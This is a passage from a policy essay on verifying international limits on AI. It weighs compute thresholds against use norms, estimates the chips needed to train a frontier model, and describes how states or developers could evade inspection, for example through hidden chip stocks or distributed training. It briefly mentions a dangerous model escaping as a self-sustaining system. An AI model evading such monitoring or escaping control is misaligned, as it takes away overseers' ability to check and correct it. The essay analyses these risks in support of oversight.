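The argument works well against any plan to keep useful AI away from most of the world, but less well against a ceiling on the most advanced systems. Such a ceiling would leave ordinary AI alone, and inspectors would have to watch only the few places with enough chips to exceed it. If AI's value rises gradually with capability, a country that cheats a little gains only a little, so imperfect inspections would be more tolerable. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Much of the disagreement depends on that judgement, because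 people who expect a sudden, decisive advance will think a small violation could be fatal.

The article recommends standards for particular sectors instead of an "IAEA for AI", with bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as models. The FDA is a strict model, because it must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. AI Frontiers has also published the opposite case, that the United States and China could make a slowdown work by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

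### What an inspector would have to see

A limit on training compute is easier to check than most norms on use because breaking it takes so much equipment. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's law, and a developer wants to exceed it in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An advanced chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, the developer would need about 29,000 chips.

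chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000

The chips needed to train a leading model would use about 20 megawatts before cooling, at around 700 watts each. The developer would have to buy them from a handful of suppliers, find a building and connect it to a large power supply. Running a model for a forbidden use may take only one server. *The Closing Window* draws a similar contrast between the 10,000 or 100,000 chips needed to train a leading model and the few needed to run it.

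| | Limit on training compute | Ban on a use |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks the rule | A training run above 10^26 FLOP | One forbidden task, such as choosing a target without approval |
| Equipment | About 29,000 chips for 100 days | Perhaps one server |
| Signs outside the building | Chip orders, construction, power lines, heat | Usually none |
| What inspectors must learn | How much computing the chips did, and whether it was training | Which tasks people gave the model and what they did with the answers |
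| Secrets at risk | The size and timing of training runs | Military plans, police files, customers' data |

Inspectors enforcing a limit on the size of computing runs need not ask what the developer wants the model for. The 1946 plan to control uranium itself had the same attraction. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that a regime that tries to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing is less likely to detect a violation in time than one that forbids every run above a certain size.

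Inspectors have to discover a violation before the violator benefits from it. A training run that gives other countries 100 days to notice and react when it uses 29,000 chips would take only about 29 days with 100,000. A useful treaty would therefore have to cover large groups of chips before anyone misuses them.

*The Closing Window* describes such a treaty. Governments would move all but small groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let rival countries check the results. Devices on the chips would help show that nobody was using them for forbidden training. People could keep using existing models. The paper compares this to the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites even though they distrusted each other.

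### Ways around the check

A country might keep chips at a secret military site, refuse to let inspectors into a known one, or build up a hidden stock before the treaty began. Satellite pictures, electricity records and purchase documents would reveal some of these sites, but a country that bought or smuggled its chips in small batches would be harder to catch.

A developer could also use *distributed training*, spreading the work over many small data centres, each below the size that inspectors monitor. This is slower and more difficult because the sites must keep exchanging results, but companies are publishing better methods for it. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller sites, but that would require many more inspections.

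A limit on training compute alone would miss *inference*, the compute used to run a model, even though extra reasoning at that stage improves models such as o1. Inspectors may also struggle to tell training and inference apart, because in reinforcement learning a model generates large numbers of attempts, which looks much like ordinary use. *The Closing Window* suggests that if neither side trusted the monitoring devices, the two sides could disconnect the chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. Disconnecting the chips would be convincing, but it would also end the ordinary use that made the treaty tolerable.

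The most predictable problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *The Closing Window* reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a developer needs only one twenty-seventh of the original compute after three years, or about 1,100 chips for 100 days.

| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples yearly | Chips needed if it rises 60-fold yearly |
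|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 480 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,100 | Less than 1 |

A site with 1,100 chips uses less than one megawatt and could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial building. The 60-fold estimate is at the extreme end, and few people would plan on that rate lasting three years. But the estimates vary so widely that governments cannot know whether they have one year or several to build an inspection system.

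Governments could lower the threshold every year, which would bring more companies and universities under inspection. They could also restrict research that makes training more efficient. *The Closing Window* argues that a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restriction of this kind. This would be a severe step, because inspectors would have to interview scientists and watch for secret research programmes. The controls would also be far less effective if AI systems could do research by themselves.

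The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has proposed moving from compute thresholds to capability thresholds, because it too expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall. A capability threshold would track the danger more closely and would not go out of date as that compute falls. But developers have to build and test a model to learn its capabilities, and inspectors have to be inside the company to see the results. Rivals would therefore lose the ability to check each other from outside, which makes limits on compute attractive to them.

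### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window*, from August 2026, examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. Its author, Peter Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. He describes 15 ways governments could lose this option and sorts them into four groups: they lose track of the hardware, training thresholds stop working, somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible.

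Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse. People cannot be made to forget a more efficient training method or a wholly new approach to AI. Nobody can reliably undo the building of a dangerous model, its release, or its escape as a system that keeps itself running. Even a willing developer could not prove that it had deleted such a model. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

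He counts six others as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips and society's dependence on AI. He considers four reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspection and AI companies' political influence. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, without probabilities, and he admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are.

The ratings imply that a government that starts with use norms alone would neglect more urgent problems. An agreement on weapons or nuclear launch may build trust and so make states readier to accept inspections, but Barnett thinks governments can overcome refusal of inspections later. Use norms do not address the more urgent tasks of slowing the spread of chips, tracking them better and preventing the training of a dangerous model.

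Such norms also take years to negotiate, which makes the problem worse. The states discussing autonomous weapons have given themselves until 2028 to draft an instrument that may not be binding. If efficiency triples each year, the number of chips in the example will fall from 29,000 to 3,200 by then. A delay like the 47 years between the ban on using biological weapons and the ban on possessing them would be far too long.

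Defenders of use norms can answer that governments don't have to choose between those norms and limits on capability. Barnett also recommends diplomacy, and his other suggestions are modest compared with a ban. Governments could require chips to prove their location before they work, keep chipmaking machines in few countries, fund research on monitoring, and place resident inspectors in AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does in power stations. The United States and China could tell each other where their main AI data centres are. They could start in their existing dialogue on incidents, and neither would have to limit anything yet. Most of these measures would also be useful to a government that never wanted a ban, because it would learn what its own companies and its rivals were doing.

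### Who would control the limit?

Enforcing a limit on capability could concentrate power, because whoever decides which training runs may go ahead could favour their allies. Emery‑Xu and colleagues see this danger most clearly in an international monopoly. Such a monopoly would need less intrusive inspections than a treaty that left chips with every country, since nobody else could build a comparable system. But a state that captured the monopoly could exclude everyone else, and poorer countries would have good reason to distrust the arrangement.

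Some of Barnett's measures would also strengthen companies that are already powerful. He suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, who would instead get access through large cloud providers, because inspectors can watch a few big data centres more easily than many small ones. The cloud providers would then control the equipment that their smaller competitors need. He also expects that enforcement might require military force in extreme cases, which in practice only a few countries could use.

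A slowdown that the companies arrange themselves has a similar weakness. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. An agreement between the leading companies, with a waiver from competition law, could look very much like a cartel. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but warned against control by "a handful of entities". These concerns are a reason to let an elected government set the terms, though they don't prove that Amodei was insincere, and a rule can be wise even if it helps the person who proposes it.

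Even without a limit, power may become concentrated. A company whose models help to build better models could get far ahead of everyone else, which is the hegemony that Emery‑Xu and colleagues list as their last option. A ceiling that applies to the leader would let others catch up. That is an advantage for anyone worried about unchecked power, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues count it as a drawback, because several rivals close to a breakthrough may all be tempted to cheat, whereas a leader far ahead has time to be careful.

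The effect therefore depends on whom the limit binds. Export controls bind other countries and protect the leader, while the leader loses most under a common ceiling. Emery‑Xu and colleagues also discuss technical ways to share control, such as large data centres that cannot start a training run unless several governments each supply a digital key. Any one of these governments could block a dangerous run, but none could start one alone. Researchers have not yet shown that such a system would be secure against the states that use it.

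The date a ceiling takes effect would also matter. If one company already had a model above the ceiling, it would hold a model that nobody else could lawfully build. Governments could order the company to destroy it, but rivals could not confirm that every copy was gone.
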